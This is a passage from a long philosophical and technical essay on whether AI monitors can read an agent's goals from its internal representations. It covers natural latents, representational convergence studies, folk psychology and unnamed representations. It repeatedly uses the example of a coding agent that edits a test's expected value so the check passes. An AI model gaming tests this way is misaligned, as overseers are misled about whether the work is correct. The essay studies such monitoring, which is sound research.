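A variable that meets both is a natural latent. In practice the conditions usually hold only approximately.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and we split the flips into two halves of 500. If the first half contains 310 heads, we should expect about 310 in the second, so the halves are informative about each other. But if we already knew that the coin lands heads 62% of the time, the first half would tell us nothing more about the second. The bias therefore mediates between the halves. We can also estimate it from either half alone, with a standard error of

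$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

Adding the other 500 flips only narrows this to about 0.016. So each half approximately determines the bias, and would nearly always determine a coarser summary, such as the bias rounded to the nearest tenth.

Neither condition is enough without the other. A complete record of the first half meets the mediation condition trivially, but we can't reconstruct it from the second half. A set-up from *Natural Latents: The Math* shows the opposite failure. Alice and Bob each flip the coin 1,000 times and take the median of their flips, which records only whether heads or tails came up more often. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the two medians will agree about 98% of the time, so we can usually recover the result from either person's flips. But the median doesn't meet the mediation condition, because even when we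 know that heads were in the majority, learning that Alice got 900 heads should still make us expect about 900 from Bob.

The two conditions together guarantee a translation, and the proof is short in the exact case. Suppose Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and Bob can recover his latent $\Lambda_B$ from either part. Given $\Lambda_A$, the two parts are independent, yet calculating $\Lambda_B$ from $X_1$ must always give the same value as calculating it from $X_2$. Independent quantities can always agree only if they don't vary, so each value of $\Lambda_A$ allows only one value of $\Lambda_B$. If both latents meet both conditions, the same reasoning works in the other direction, and each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also argue that, without further constraints, natural latents are the only latents for which a translation is guaranteed.

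This result is useful for a monitor because it holds however Bob's network is built, as long as Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. Choosing the parts can be tricky. If they are individual dogs, for instance, the general properties of dogs fail the redundancy condition, because the one dog we examine might have three legs. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* solves this by using large random sets of dogs as the parts, with perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 dogs in each.

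Some systems have no short summary. Whether a password opens a file, for example, depends on every character. Wentworth can reply that he claims only that most systems have summaries, and that the success of science supports this. But science has succeeded best where people have found good summaries, so its success is weaker evidence about subjects such as psychology, where people are still looking for them. *Natural Abstractions*, by Jenner, Lang and Chan, separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's proposed mathematical description of those abstractions in terms of redundant information. The hypothesis could be true even if the description is wrong.

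### Why learning should find the same summaries

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this comparison, the training data are the shadows, and the networks are recovering the real things that cast them.

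Huh and colleagues suggested three pressures that could make networks' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to reach the best available representation, if there is one. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple solutions among those that fit the data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

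For one idealised case they have a proof. It concerns networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data and a smooth enough world, such a network places observations $a$ and $b$ so that their similarity is, up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

where $P(a \mid b)$ is the chance of $a$ near $b$. If thunder occurs in 1% of all moments but in 20% of moments near lightning, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3. Now suppose every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. The picture of thunder then occurs near the picture of lightning exactly as often as the two sentences occur near each other. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on sentences would therefore learn the same similarities.

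Huh and colleagues acknowledge that pictures and sentences don't correspond like this in the real world. They doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They argue that representations will align to the extent that the inputs contain the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models.

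Another objection is that networks learn differently from people. A reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a network but wouldn't fool a person. Human perception seems to have a bias towards smoothness that networks lack, so a theorem about convergence may hold only for certain learning methods. A defender could reply that enough varied data will outweigh such differences, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence for convergence in networks that learn to predict an environment, with limits that depend on the network's architecture.

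### Measuring convergence

Two networks can represent the same things with completely different numbers, so researchers compare the relations between items. The measure that Huh and colleagues preferred uses nearest neighbours. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, a vision model picks out the ten pictures it represents most similarly. For the matching caption, a language model picks out its ten most similar captions. The score is the share of the two lists that overlaps, averaged over all items:

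$$s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| N_A(i) \cap N_B(i) \right|$$

Here $n$ is 1,024, $k$ is 10, and $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the lists for item $i$. A score of 1 means identical lists, and unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks were also more alike. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16. This means that when each model's ten closest matches for an item were compared, the two lists shared fewer than two items on average. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

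Other measures use the whole table of similarities, which for 1,024 items covers more than half a million pairs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is roughly a correlation between two such tables. It is a global measure because it counts distant pairs as well as close ones.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. First, wider vectors leave more room for chance correlations. Some models in the comparison had vectors with up to eight times as many numbers as the test had items, and the expected CKA score of unrelated representations grows with this ratio. Second, deeper models offer more chances to find a high score by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best pair. Two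 models with 40 and 24 layers give 960 pairs.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture got a random one, then repeated the entire comparison, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles give the range of scores that luck can produce. If $\tau$ is the threshold that luck exceeds only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right)$$

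For instance, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 items. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours but not in the distances between items. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker evidence that global similarity rises with ability, but it isn't evidence that there is no such trend.

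Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned the local agreement too. In a collection of only 1,024 items, two models may share a neighbour because nothing closer is available, so the researchers enlarged the collection. For one vision model and one language model, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models that used the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. A vision model might reasonably match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might just as reasonably match the car's caption with one about the same make, whatever the pose.

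Agreement was stable when the list of neighbours grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that vision and language share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that the newer ones no longer followed the upward trend of 2024 when ranked by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued on two of the older measures of language ability.

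*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argued that these studies conflict partly because they apply tests of different strength. Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer comparison than ten out of 1,024, so at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes from the larger pool. Shi and colleagues also challenged the correction for luck. When researchers report the best pair of layers, the luck threshold can rise with model size, and subtracting it can remove a real trend. In one family of models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, a fall they could predict from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the global trend kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question.

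These disputes don't undermine agreement on broad categories, but a monitor often has to make finer distinctions, such as whether an agent that edits a test is cheating or doing maintenance. Two models could share the category "editing a test" and still group such edits differently.

### Whether human concepts are among the summaries

The comparisons so far have been between networks. Research on colour provides some evidence that connects them with human concepts. Huh and colleagues, following earlier work by Abdou and co-authors, estimated how similar colours are from the words that appear near colour words in text, and separately from which colours occur together in photographs. Both sets of estimates roughly matched the similarities that people perceive.

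*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews many other comparisons. In one, Du and colleagues used 4.7 million judgements from people and two AI models about which of several objects is the odd one out. The judgements covered 1,854 objects, and the researchers summarised each set of judgements in 66 dimensions. The models' dimensions were mostly easy to interpret, with labels such as "animal-related", and corresponded closely to the human ones. Other results in the review are much weaker. When He and colleagues compared language models with electrical activity in the brains of people listening to stories, the best average correlation was 0.086.

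A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objected that examples like dogs are circular. If we assume that dogs are a kind of thing and then look for the summary that makes them one, we will probably find it. The reader suggested thermodynamics as a better model, because it started from the observation that heat can move things and arrived at entropy later. The objection applies to using large sets of dogs as the parts, since we must already recognise dogs to assemble the sets. It has less force against the colour study, because nobody built the look of colours into the text model, and the similarities it found between colours could have turned out differently.

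Human languages also use different summaries. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian requires speakers to distinguish lighter from darker blue, while English has one general word for both. A defender of shared categories can reply that both languages divide the same underlying space, so we can translate between them by saying "light blue". Such translation would be enough for a monitor, provided the space is shared.

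Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is good evidence for a shared structure but don't think we should call it a fundamental level of reality. All the data come from human activity on Earth. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they build the instruments and the learning algorithms, so the shared structure might reflect human brains or surroundings. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the apparent agreement might be spurious correlation. Shuffling the captions helps to rule out chance, but it can't rule out a common source such as the habits of photographers.

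These are serious objections to the claim that all capable minds share categories. Huh and colleagues themselves warn that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which may partly explain the resemblance. The problem is smaller for a monitor, because the networks it needs to monitor were trained by people on data from the human world. Convergence that holds only for such networks would still be useful.

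### From trees to goals

At first, goals seem to summarise behaviour well. If we know that a colleague wants to catch the 5:40 train, we can predict that she will leave the meeting early, turn down a coffee and take a taxi if the bus is late. Knowing this one goal lets us predict her behaviour in situations that otherwise have little in common. The ordinary concepts of belief and desire help us predict a great deal, although some philosophers, called eliminative materialists, deny that even people have beliefs and desires as we ordinarily conceive of them.

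It is less clear whether a goal meets the conditions for a natural latent. For the coding agent that changed the expected number of days in a test from 31 to 30, we could take two large batches of its sessions as the parts. The batches might be independent given a summary such as "makes the check pass in the easiest way", and we might be able to recover that summary from either batch. But the summary describes how the agent generally behaves, while the monitor's goal field is supposed to describe what the agent is aiming at in a particular session.

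Redundancy fails if the parts are the steps of a single session, because the early steps are compatible with several goals. The agent opened the test file before it changed the number, but an honest programmer would have opened the file too. A person can usually recover the goal after the edit, but the purpose of reading the internal state was to find it earlier.

A more basic problem is that a good summary of a system's behaviour need not be stored inside the system. The coin's bias is an excellent summary of its flips, and two people who study the flips will agree on it, but no part of the coin stores the number 0.62. The bias comes from the coin's shape and the way someone throws it. Similarly, "goal" could be the best summary of an agent's behaviour without being a variable in the agent's network that a monitor could read. The argument does support the claim that a capable observer of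 the agent would represent its goal.

One reply is that an agent, unlike a coin, probably has to keep track of an outcome somewhere to pursue it through many unexpected obstacles. This is plausible for an agent that makes long plans and revises them, but much less so for one that has learned a large collection of habits that each happen to lead towards passing tests. We can't use natural latents to determine which kind of agent we have, because the conditions concern what can be inferred from the parts, not how the agent produces them.

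### The argument from human text

A simpler argument for human categories doesn't need any claim about all capable minds. Language models learn from human text, and tracking what people want and believe helps to predict that text. So a good model of human text would have to learn the categories of human psychology, even if they were only a human convention with no basis in the structure of the world.

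This seems a strong argument that models represent our mental categories. It also offers a rival explanation for much of the evidence about convergence, because captions are human text and most photographs show what somebody thought worth photographing. Among the vision models that Huh and colleagues studied, those trained with language agreed more closely with language models, but the agreement decreased after further training to classify images. This suggests that the training signal affects the categories, and that later training can weaken what a model learned from language.

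Critics usually reply that this argument shows only that models represent human concepts, not that they use them in their own processing. A historian can know exactly how alchemists classified metals without using their categories to reason about metals.

The distinction between modelling a goal and acting on one is less sharp for a language model than for the historian, because a language model produces behaviour by continuing text. If it writes a character's next action by first representing what the character wants, then that representation helps produce the action. The same could be true when the character is the assistant itself, as in the persona selection model, a proposal by Marks, Lindsey and Olah that training selects and refines one character from the many a model can simulate. In that case, modelling a goal and acting on it would be largely the same process.

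Researchers could test this with the interventions described earlier. They would find the pattern that represents "wants the test to pass" in stories about programmers, then check whether it is also active when the agent works on its own task. If it is, they could replace it with the pattern for "wants the function to be correct". If the inherited category guides the agent's own work, the agent should then start to repair the function. If the replacement changes what the agent writes about fictional programmers but not which file it edits, its concept of goals doesn't guide its own work. A coding agent might well show this second result after long training on rewards for completed tasks, since those rewards depend only on its outputs.

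### Two gaps

Even if future measurements show that capable models share their finest distinctions, people might still not understand what the models have converged on. Pierucci and colleagues argue that any two independently trained systems could arrive at the same internal distinction without there being an adequate human description of it. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models, given detailed captions of pictures from the same category, ranked the similarities between those pictures almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Those correlations don't show which properties the ranking depends on, or whether a person could name them. Convergence would make finding out what those properties are more worthwhile, because an explanation for one model would probably apply to the others.

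The other gap is that nearly all the measurements above concern photographs, captions, colours and everyday objects, rather than minds. Huh and colleagues' example of something a picture can't convey is a state of mind, a belief in freedom of speech. Their explanation for convergence also applies less well to a network's own goals. They argue that models become alike because they learn from data that a single reality produced. People's goals are part of that reality, and the text contains many traces of them. A new network's goals are mostly absent from its original training text, because people wrote that text before the network existed. Learning to predict the text therefore puts little direct pressure on the network to represent its own goals in any particular form.

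Researchers could extend the existing methods to goals by replacing the 1,024 pictures with 1,024 recorded sessions of coding agents and comparing which sessions different models represent as similar. If the models grouped the sessions by what each agent was trying to do, and not by programming language or length, that would be the first evidence of this kind about goals. However, it would only cover goals that the models observe in other agents, while a monitor has to report the goal of the agent it is attached to.

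## What the dispute over human psychological categories shows

If all capable minds share categories such as belief, desire, memory and attention, these categories should at least match the structure of the human brain. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether they do, mostly without AI in mind.

Philosophers use the term "folk psychology" for our everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe, want, hope and fear. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, argue that the term is ambiguous. It can refer to what people explicitly say about the mind or to the unspoken knowledge they use to predict each other, and what they say could be false even if that knowledge is sound.

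### Everyday psychology as a false theory

Eliminative materialism is the thesis that folk psychology is so badly wrong that neuroscience will eventually replace it. On this view, beliefs don't exist, so neuroscience won't discover what they are made of. Churchland (1981) gave the best-known argument for the thesis in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*.

He starts from the premise that folk psychology is a theory. We predict each other well, and he thinks that we could only do this by relying on rough laws. For example, if someone wants an outcome, believes that a certain action would bring it about and is able to take that action, then the person will take it unless other desires or better plans get in the way. Churchland points out that such laws have the same form as laws of physics:

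- If $x$ has mass $m$ and a net force $f$ acts on it, then $x$ accelerates at $f/m$.
- If $x$ fears that $p$, then $x$ desires that not-$p$.

The physical law relies on relations between numbers, and the psychological law relies on relations between propositions.

The theory that people have beliefs is empirical, so it could turn out to be false, and introspection can't rule that out. People were once sure they could see the heavens turn around the Earth each day, and Churchland thinks our certainty about having beliefs could be just as misplaced.

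He then argues that the theory has a poor record. Folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, differences in intelligence, or how someone catches a ball on the run. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and it covers less than it once did, because people no longer explain the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of human beings, in which beliefs and desires have no place. Churchland concludes that a theory with this record is a serious candidate for elimination, but he says the facts do not yet support a stronger claim.

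Most of the explanatory failures are weak evidence against folk psychology. Failing to explain earthquakes doesn't make a theory of tides false, and Churchland grants that the failures alone show only that folk psychology is superficial. Learning is a harder case because, if it consists of storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, it's unclear how an infant could learn to have them in the first place. The lack of progress could mean that the theory is a dead end, or that it already works well enough for daily life. The claim that folk psychology is isolated from neuroscience bears most directly on whether mental categories match anything in the brain, but in 1981 it was largely a forecast about what neuroscientists would find.

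Functionalists object that we shouldn't expect beliefs to match anything in neuroscience. In their view, a belief is any state that plays a certain causal role, and very different physical systems could have such states. If they are right, the categories could be universal even though brains and computers have little in common.

Churchland replies that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way. Alchemists explained the behaviour of metals by spirits, one of which they called mercury. Faced with modern chemistry, a clever alchemist could have said that "being ensouled by mercury" was really a functional state, namely a disposition to shine, to melt when heated and to combine with other matter in the same state. This kind of defence would rescue almost any failed theory. It also assumes what the functionalist needs to show, that beliefs and desires capture the important features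 all cognitive systems share. Churchland accepts that cognition might be a matter of abstract organisation, but he doubts that the right description of it would look much like folk psychology.

The alchemy story shows that functional definitions are so easy to write that having one isn't enough to justify keeping a category. It doesn't show that belief is as bad a category as the alchemist's mercury. Churchland says that alchemists owed their successes more to practical skills learned from a master than to their theory. But when we predict that a colleague will leave early because she wants to catch a train, our prediction seems to depend on the desire we attribute to her.

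He also suggests what might replace folk psychology. The real states of the brain may be complicated shapes in a space with four or five dimensions, and a sentence may be a one-dimensional projection of such a shape. Sentences would then keep some information about the state behind them but lose most of it. To show how large the loss might be, he compares speech with the cable of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Even if each fibre carried only one bit per second, the cable could carry 200 million bits per second, at least 400,000 times as many as spoken English, which carries fewer than 500. But this comparison concerns capacity, and much of what the fibres carry could be redundant, so we can't conclude that language misses nearly everything.

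A popular objection is that eliminative materialism refutes itself, because anyone who asserts it must believe it. This objection assumes the very theory that eliminative materialism disputes. Churchland compares it to telling someone who denies that vital spirit exists that he must have it, since he would otherwise be dead.

### Networks without separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, gave an example of a system that has knowledge but seems to have no beliefs. They start from the claim that folk psychology requires beliefs and desires to be separate states that have meanings and individually cause behaviour and other mental states. They call this propositional modularity.

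Two of their examples show why the claim is plausible. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This makes sense only if he can lose one belief at a time. Alice goes to her office, where she wants to send some e-mails and talk to her research assistant. Either desire would have been enough to make her go. Folk psychology allows that she went only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, and that her desire to send e-mails was present but played no part.

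The researchers then trained a small neural network, Network A, to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each statement was a string of 16 ones and zeros. The first half stood for the animal and the second for the property. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

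If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network stores all of this knowledge in 73 numbers (68 connection weights and five constants). The answer to "Dogs have fur" depends on 41 of them, most of which also affect other answers. Ramsey and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask which stored belief produced a given answer.

The researchers trained a second network, Network B, on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its numbers differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part held the added statement. Both networks "know" that dogs have fur, but the researchers could find no feature of the weights and units that all such networks would share. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine psychological group, but a theory of these networks would not treat the networks that "know" it as a genuine group.

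Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, and such networks describe thinking itself and not just the hardware beneath it, beliefs don't exist. They took no position on whether human memory does work like this.

One objection is that the networks might store beliefs separately in a way that nobody had noticed. The researchers conceded that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to critics to show that it was likely. A simple calculation shows that the possibility is a real one. Suppose a memory consists of two weights, $w = (0.6, 0.3)$, and answers a question with a weighted sum of the numbers in the question's code:

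$$
\begin{aligned}
(0.6, 0.3)\cdot(1, 1) &= 0.9\\
(0.6, 0.3)\cdot(1, -1) &= 0.3
\end{aligned}
$$

We can treat the answers as degrees of confidence in two statements. Subtracting $(0.15, -0.15)$ from the weights erases the second memory and leaves $(0.45, 0.45)$. The answer to the first question is still 0.9, and the answer to the second is now 0. Erasing one memory therefore changed both weights without affecting the other memory, so widespread differences between Networks A and B don't show that their memories are inseparable.

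The example works because the two codes are at right angles. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" have the same first half, and the units don't simply add up their inputs, so it might not be possible to separate the memories as cleanly.

Chalmers describes a later experiment that comes closer to testing this. Meng and colleagues disrupted a language model's activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower" until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer did most to bring "Paris" back, apart from restoring those just before the output. Researchers can alter this layer to make a model say that the tower is in Rome, and the model will then advise people who want to see the tower to fly there.

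The experiment suggests that a network can store something separable but narrower than a belief, a possibility that neither side of the 1990 argument had quite described. The change looks a lot like replacing one belief, but Chalmers notes that the altered model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who thought the tower was in Rome could use that belief in both directions.

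Another suggestion is that a belief could be the pattern of activity that a statement produces in the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues reply that this activity is too brief. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it. A network's disposition to produce the pattern would last long enough, but the researchers deny that one such disposition can be active while the others are idle. Folk psychology requires that beliefs can be active separately, because a detective who knows relevant facts about the hotel and the train may use either set of facts, or both, to infer that the butler is lying.

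### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

The argument from networks fails if folk psychology never claimed that beliefs were separate parts of the brain. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends a view of this kind, comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is an abstraction that helps us predict when the object will tip over, and nobody expects to find it by cutting the object open. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the socks he has ever lost. This point is just as precisely defined but has no use.

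Dennett explains what makes some abstractions better than others in terms of patterns. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. In his example, an image has 900 dots in ten rows, each alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones, with some random errors added. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, we can describe the stripes briefly and list the exceptions at about 10 bits each, which takes about 90 bits plus the description of the stripes.

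With more errors, listing exceptions one by one becomes wasteful, but better codes exist. If a share $p$ of the dots is wrong at random, the best possible code for the errors needs about

$$900\,\big[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

bits. When a quarter of the dots are wrong, this is about 730 bits, so the stripes still save something. At one half it reaches 900, the saving is gone, and by this standard the image has no pattern.

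Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind in what people do. We find them by taking the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. The predictions can be useful even when they are rough. He estimates that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90 percent of an opponent's legal moves, which would leave about three moves out of 30.

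In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Some computers meet this definition. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts if it's useful to predict its behaviour by assuming that it will act rationally, whether or not it really has beliefs.

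Dennett's account makes belief and desire close to universal among systems that act sensibly, because it makes no claim about what is inside them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett places at the opposite end of the debate from Churchland, expected to find the pattern of belief in the brain itself, as formulas in a language of thought. If Dennett is right, we could search a brain completely, find nothing that corresponds to a particular belief, and still be correct to ascribe it.

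Alice's trip to the office shows a drawback of this view. Her behaviour on the day is the same whichever desire moved her. Asking what she would have done if her assistant had been ill may not settle which one it was, because her wish to send e-mails could then have become active and she might have gone anyway. If there is a fact about which desire moved her, it is probably a fact about what happened inside her. Someone who follows Dennett can say that there is no such fact, or that some finer pattern in her behaviour would reveal it. The first answer gives up a distinction that people often care about, for instance when they ask whether a colleague acted from kindness or ambition.

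Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, draws another conclusion from the comparison with noisy images: a belief report describes what someone believes without specifying it exactly, and no description captures all the detail. If so, "she believes the train is late" could be accurate while leaving out much that affects what she does next.

### Mental functions and brain regions

Brain imaging has allowed researchers to look for the mismatch that Churchland expected. In the simplest kind of match, each mental function would have its own brain region, used for nothing else. Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2005 that the relation is many-to-many. Naming a picture, for example, engages many regions, and each of them also takes part in other tasks.

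This makes it risky to infer a mental process from activity in a region, a step that neuroscientists call reverse inference. In 2006, Russell Poldrack used Bayes' rule to show how risky it is, with Broca's area as his example. This region in the frontal lobe has a long association with speech. Let $L$ mean that a task involves language and $A$ that the area is active. Then

$$P(L\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid L)\,P(L)}{P(A\mid L)\,P(L)+P(A\mid \text{not }L)\,P(\text{not }L)}$$

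Some invented round numbers show how this works. Suppose the area is active in 20% of language studies and 10% of other studies. If we thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that the task involved language, then

$$P(L\mid A)=\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}\approx0.67$$

If we started at 20%, we would reach only 33%. In both cases the activity doubles the odds. The activity would be strong evidence only if it were rare in studies without language. If the area were active in only 1% of those studies, we would go from 50% to 95%. Poldrack estimated the rates from a database of published studies and found that activity in Broca's area was fairly weak evidence for language.

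A weak result like this has at least two possible explanations. "Language" may be the wrong label for what the area does, or a whole region may be too coarse a unit. Imaging studies average over many neurons, so a mental function could have its own pattern of activity within or across regions even if no region is devoted to it. The many-to-many relation between regions and functions is strong evidence against assigning each function its own brain region, but only weak evidence that the functions aren't real.

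Memory provides clearer evidence that an everyday category needs revision. Some patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region, get better at a drawing task from day to day without remembering that they have ever practised it. The word "memory" therefore covers at least two abilities, and a person can lose one while keeping the other. "Attention" seems similar, since we use the word for staying alert, concentrating on one place and ignoring distractions. Researchers have mostly responded by dividing these categories more finely rather than eliminating them.

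Other researchers have tried to derive the categories from data. Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) studied self-regulation, which includes self-control and the ability to pursue long-term aims. They gave the same people many laboratory tasks and questionnaires, then looked for a smaller set of dimensions that best summarised the results. Psychologists had used both tasks and questionnaires to study self-regulation, but the two measured largely unrelated things. The questionnaires also predicted outcomes in people's lives better than the tasks did. Self-regulation is therefore a split category in the sense used earlier, although the split was found in behaviour instead of activations.

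Beam and colleagues (2021) used the text of many published brain-imaging articles, and the brain locations reported in them, to group brain structures with the words for mental functions that tended to occur alongside them. These groups differed from the categories experts had drawn up for research and psychiatric diagnosis, and summarised new articles more consistently.

Both methods still depend partly on human categories. Psychologists designed the tasks and questionnaires with concepts such as impulsiveness in mind, and the articles describe mental functions in words that researchers already had. The statistics can regroup these concepts and show that some of them don't belong together, but they can't reveal a function that no task or word picked out. The results are still evidence that our existing list of categories isn't the right one, even for people.

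### Re-engineering the categories

Chalmers agrees with the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland that belief and desire are crude categories. He expects researchers to refine them, and he proposes a wider class that he calls generalised propositional attitudes. These attitudes needn't be of a familiar type such as belief or desire, and their objects needn't have the structure of a sentence. He includes a mouse's map-like representation of a place, because the map can be accurate or inaccurate. He also includes the states of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Because these attitudes don't require a mind, researchers can ascribe them to AI systems without first deciding whether such systems have minds.

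The class is unified mainly by a connection with action. A system with a goal will tend to do what would achieve the goal if its representation of the world were correct. Chalmers thinks some version of this principle is probably part of what it means to believe and desire, so we can expect it to hold for AI systems even if their psychology is very different from ours in other ways.

The thermostat also shows how little the principle tells us about internal structure. Suppose that its circuit keeps only the difference between the target and the current temperature, and turns the heater on whenever this difference is positive:

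$$d = 70 - 60 = 10$$

A target of 80 and a reading of 70 would give the same $d$ and the same behaviour. We can tell which description is right by looking at the dial and the room, and Chalmers allows facts about the environment to count. We can correctly ascribe both a goal and a representation to the system, even though the circuit has only one number for the two of them after the subtraction.

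Chalmers says that a system can have propositional attitudes without an architecture built around them, and that people may be such systems. His proposal is therefore compatible with much of what Ramsey and colleagues found in their networks, as long as each belief doesn't have to be a separate part of the network. It would support describing all systems that act on information in the same way, but not the claim that this description matches the internal structure of all of them.

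Chalmers's position differs from that of the alchemist, who kept the old list of spirits and redefined them so that no evidence could count against them. Chalmers is willing to change the list, and he allows that researchers may end up dispensing with some traditional attitudes. His view would resemble the alchemist's only if researchers stretched "generalised attitude" to fit whatever they found. A category wide enough to include both a thermostat and a person is already close to being stretched that far, because knowing that something belongs to it reveals very little about how that thing works.

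Even so, every capable agent may well have some state that carries information about the world and some state that directs action, and Chalmers has good reason to think that notions close to "model" and "goal" will survive. But this doesn't settle how many kinds of attitude there are, where the boundaries between them lie, or whether the same divisions apply to people and machines, all of which a universal cognitive ontology would have to specify. Chalmers in effect concedes that nobody has such an ontology yet, since he treats the categories as something for researchers to engineer over time.

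## Internal distinctions that have no human name

Even a much better list of mental categories might leave out part of what a network represents. In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues made a precise claim about this part. Let $M$ be a model's native structure, meaning every distinction that it represents and uses, and let $H$ be the distinctions in $M$ that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. What remains is

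$$X = M \setminus H$$

Pierucci and colleagues call the members of $X$ xeno-representations, though "unnamed representations" is plainer. $X$ excludes patterns that the model never uses and human concepts that the model lacks.

This claim is stronger than most claims about "alien" AI. A model might prove theorems that no person could prove, pursue a goal that no person would have, or suggest research that nobody would have thought of, and people might still understand these once they saw them. But they could point to an unnamed representation in the activations and still have no adequate concept for it. The definitions don't guarantee that such representations exist, because $X$ could be empty. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this is an empirical question, but they begin with a mathematical argument.

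### More properties than descriptions

In the broadest sense, any set of a network's possible internal states defines a property, which the states in the set have and the others don't. Three states, $a$, $b$ and $c$, therefore give eight properties: the empty set, $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{c\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$. In general, $N$ states give $2^N$ properties.

If activations could take any value in a continuous range, a network would have infinitely many possible states, and the argument starts from this assumption. A description, whether in words, mathematics or code, is a finite string of characters, so we could put all descriptions in one endless list, starting with the shortest, which means they are countable.

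No list of descriptions can cover all the properties. If the descriptions are $d_1, d_2, d_3$ and so on, we can pick a different state $s_i$ for each and build a set $P$ that includes $s_i$ exactly when the property that $d_i$ describes excludes it. $P$ then differs from each described property at $s_i$, so no description on the list picks out $P$. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that some properties have no finite description.

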